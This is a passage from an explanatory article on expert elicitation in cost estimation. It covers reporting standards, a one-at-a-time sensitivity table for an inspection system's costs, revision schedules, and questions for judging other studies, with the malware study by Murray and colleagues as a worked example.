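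That comparison includes only nine estimates that relied heavily on experts, and programmes probably turn to experts when the technology is new and hard to estimate by any method. For production estimates the two figures were 14.5% and 16.1%, a small difference. Miller also measured how much the estimates changed, not how far they were from the final cost.

Professional training has continued, with Stone's (2023) course on questioning experts, *Interviewing Subject Matter Experts*, and Malone's (2025) paper on bias, *Psychological Framework for Mitigating Bias*. But the *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025) from CAPE, the Pentagon's cost assessment office, doesn't list expert elicitation among the four basic estimating methods, though it has sections on cross-checks, sensitivity analysis and documentation.

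*Methods to elicit probability distributions from experts* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reviewed elicitations for health technology assessment and found that most reports were also too incomplete for readers to judge the elicitations properly.

### What to put in the report

A decision-maker first needs to know which inputs could change the answer. The organisers can find out by moving one input at a time between a low and a high value while holding the rest fixed.

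| Input | Low and high values | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring hours per year | 300 to 900 | $500,000 to $800,000 |
| Lost production | 0 to 40 hours | $500,000 to $700,000 |
| Hourly cost | $85 to $115 | $435,500 to $564,500 |
| Chance of repeating the training | 0.25 to 0.75 | $473,000 to $580,000 |
| Installation hours per pass | 650 to 1,500 | $472,000 to $567,000 |

The experts spent much of their time disputing installation hours, but monitoring hours, which nobody disputed, could add more than four times as much to the cost. A table like this one can miss the combined effect of inputs that rise together, so the report should also give the range from the simulation.

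The report needs a date for revising the estimate and the name of the person who will do it. The factory could copy a rule described in *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the US Defense Acquisition University. Once a weapon system is in use, the military must update its estimate of operating costs every year and record the reasons for any differences. For the inspection system, the organisers could schedule the first revision for the day the supplier's formal quotation arrives and the second for the end of the first installation trial.

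Miller's list of what actuaries record about an expert's judgement is also useful. It includes the date of the judgement and any update, the expert's relevant experience, who reviewed the judgement, and how much it affects the result.

### Questions for someone else's study

Each item that belongs in a report gives a reader something to ask about a study by other people.

| The report should contain | A reader can ask |
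| --- | --- |
| Each expert's private and final estimates, without names | Who moved, and what new fact moved them? |
| Dissenting views and the reasons for them | Does the final range include the figure of the person who disagreed most? |
| Every version of the diagram and the formula | Which steps did the group add or remove, and who asked for the change? |
| Who attended, with their jobs and any interest in the answer | Which step did nobody in the room know from experience? |
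| The inputs that drive the range | Which input would change the decision, and where did its value come from? |
| The results of every test, including the bad ones | What did anyone compare the total with, and how far off was it? |
| A revision date and a person responsible | Has anyone updated the figure since? |

The malware study does well on several of these questions. Murray and colleagues published every private and revised estimate they used, many with a written reason. Without the table of individual answers, a reader would know that the groups disagreed but not that the combined range for the hardest exercise left out everybody's final estimate. The paper also names the participants who agreed to it, one of whom was among its five authors. However, the experts gave single percentages instead of ranges, and the paper sets no date for a revision.

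If a report leaves out the private estimates, the reader can ask the organisers for them. Organisers who kept them can send a spreadsheet the same day.
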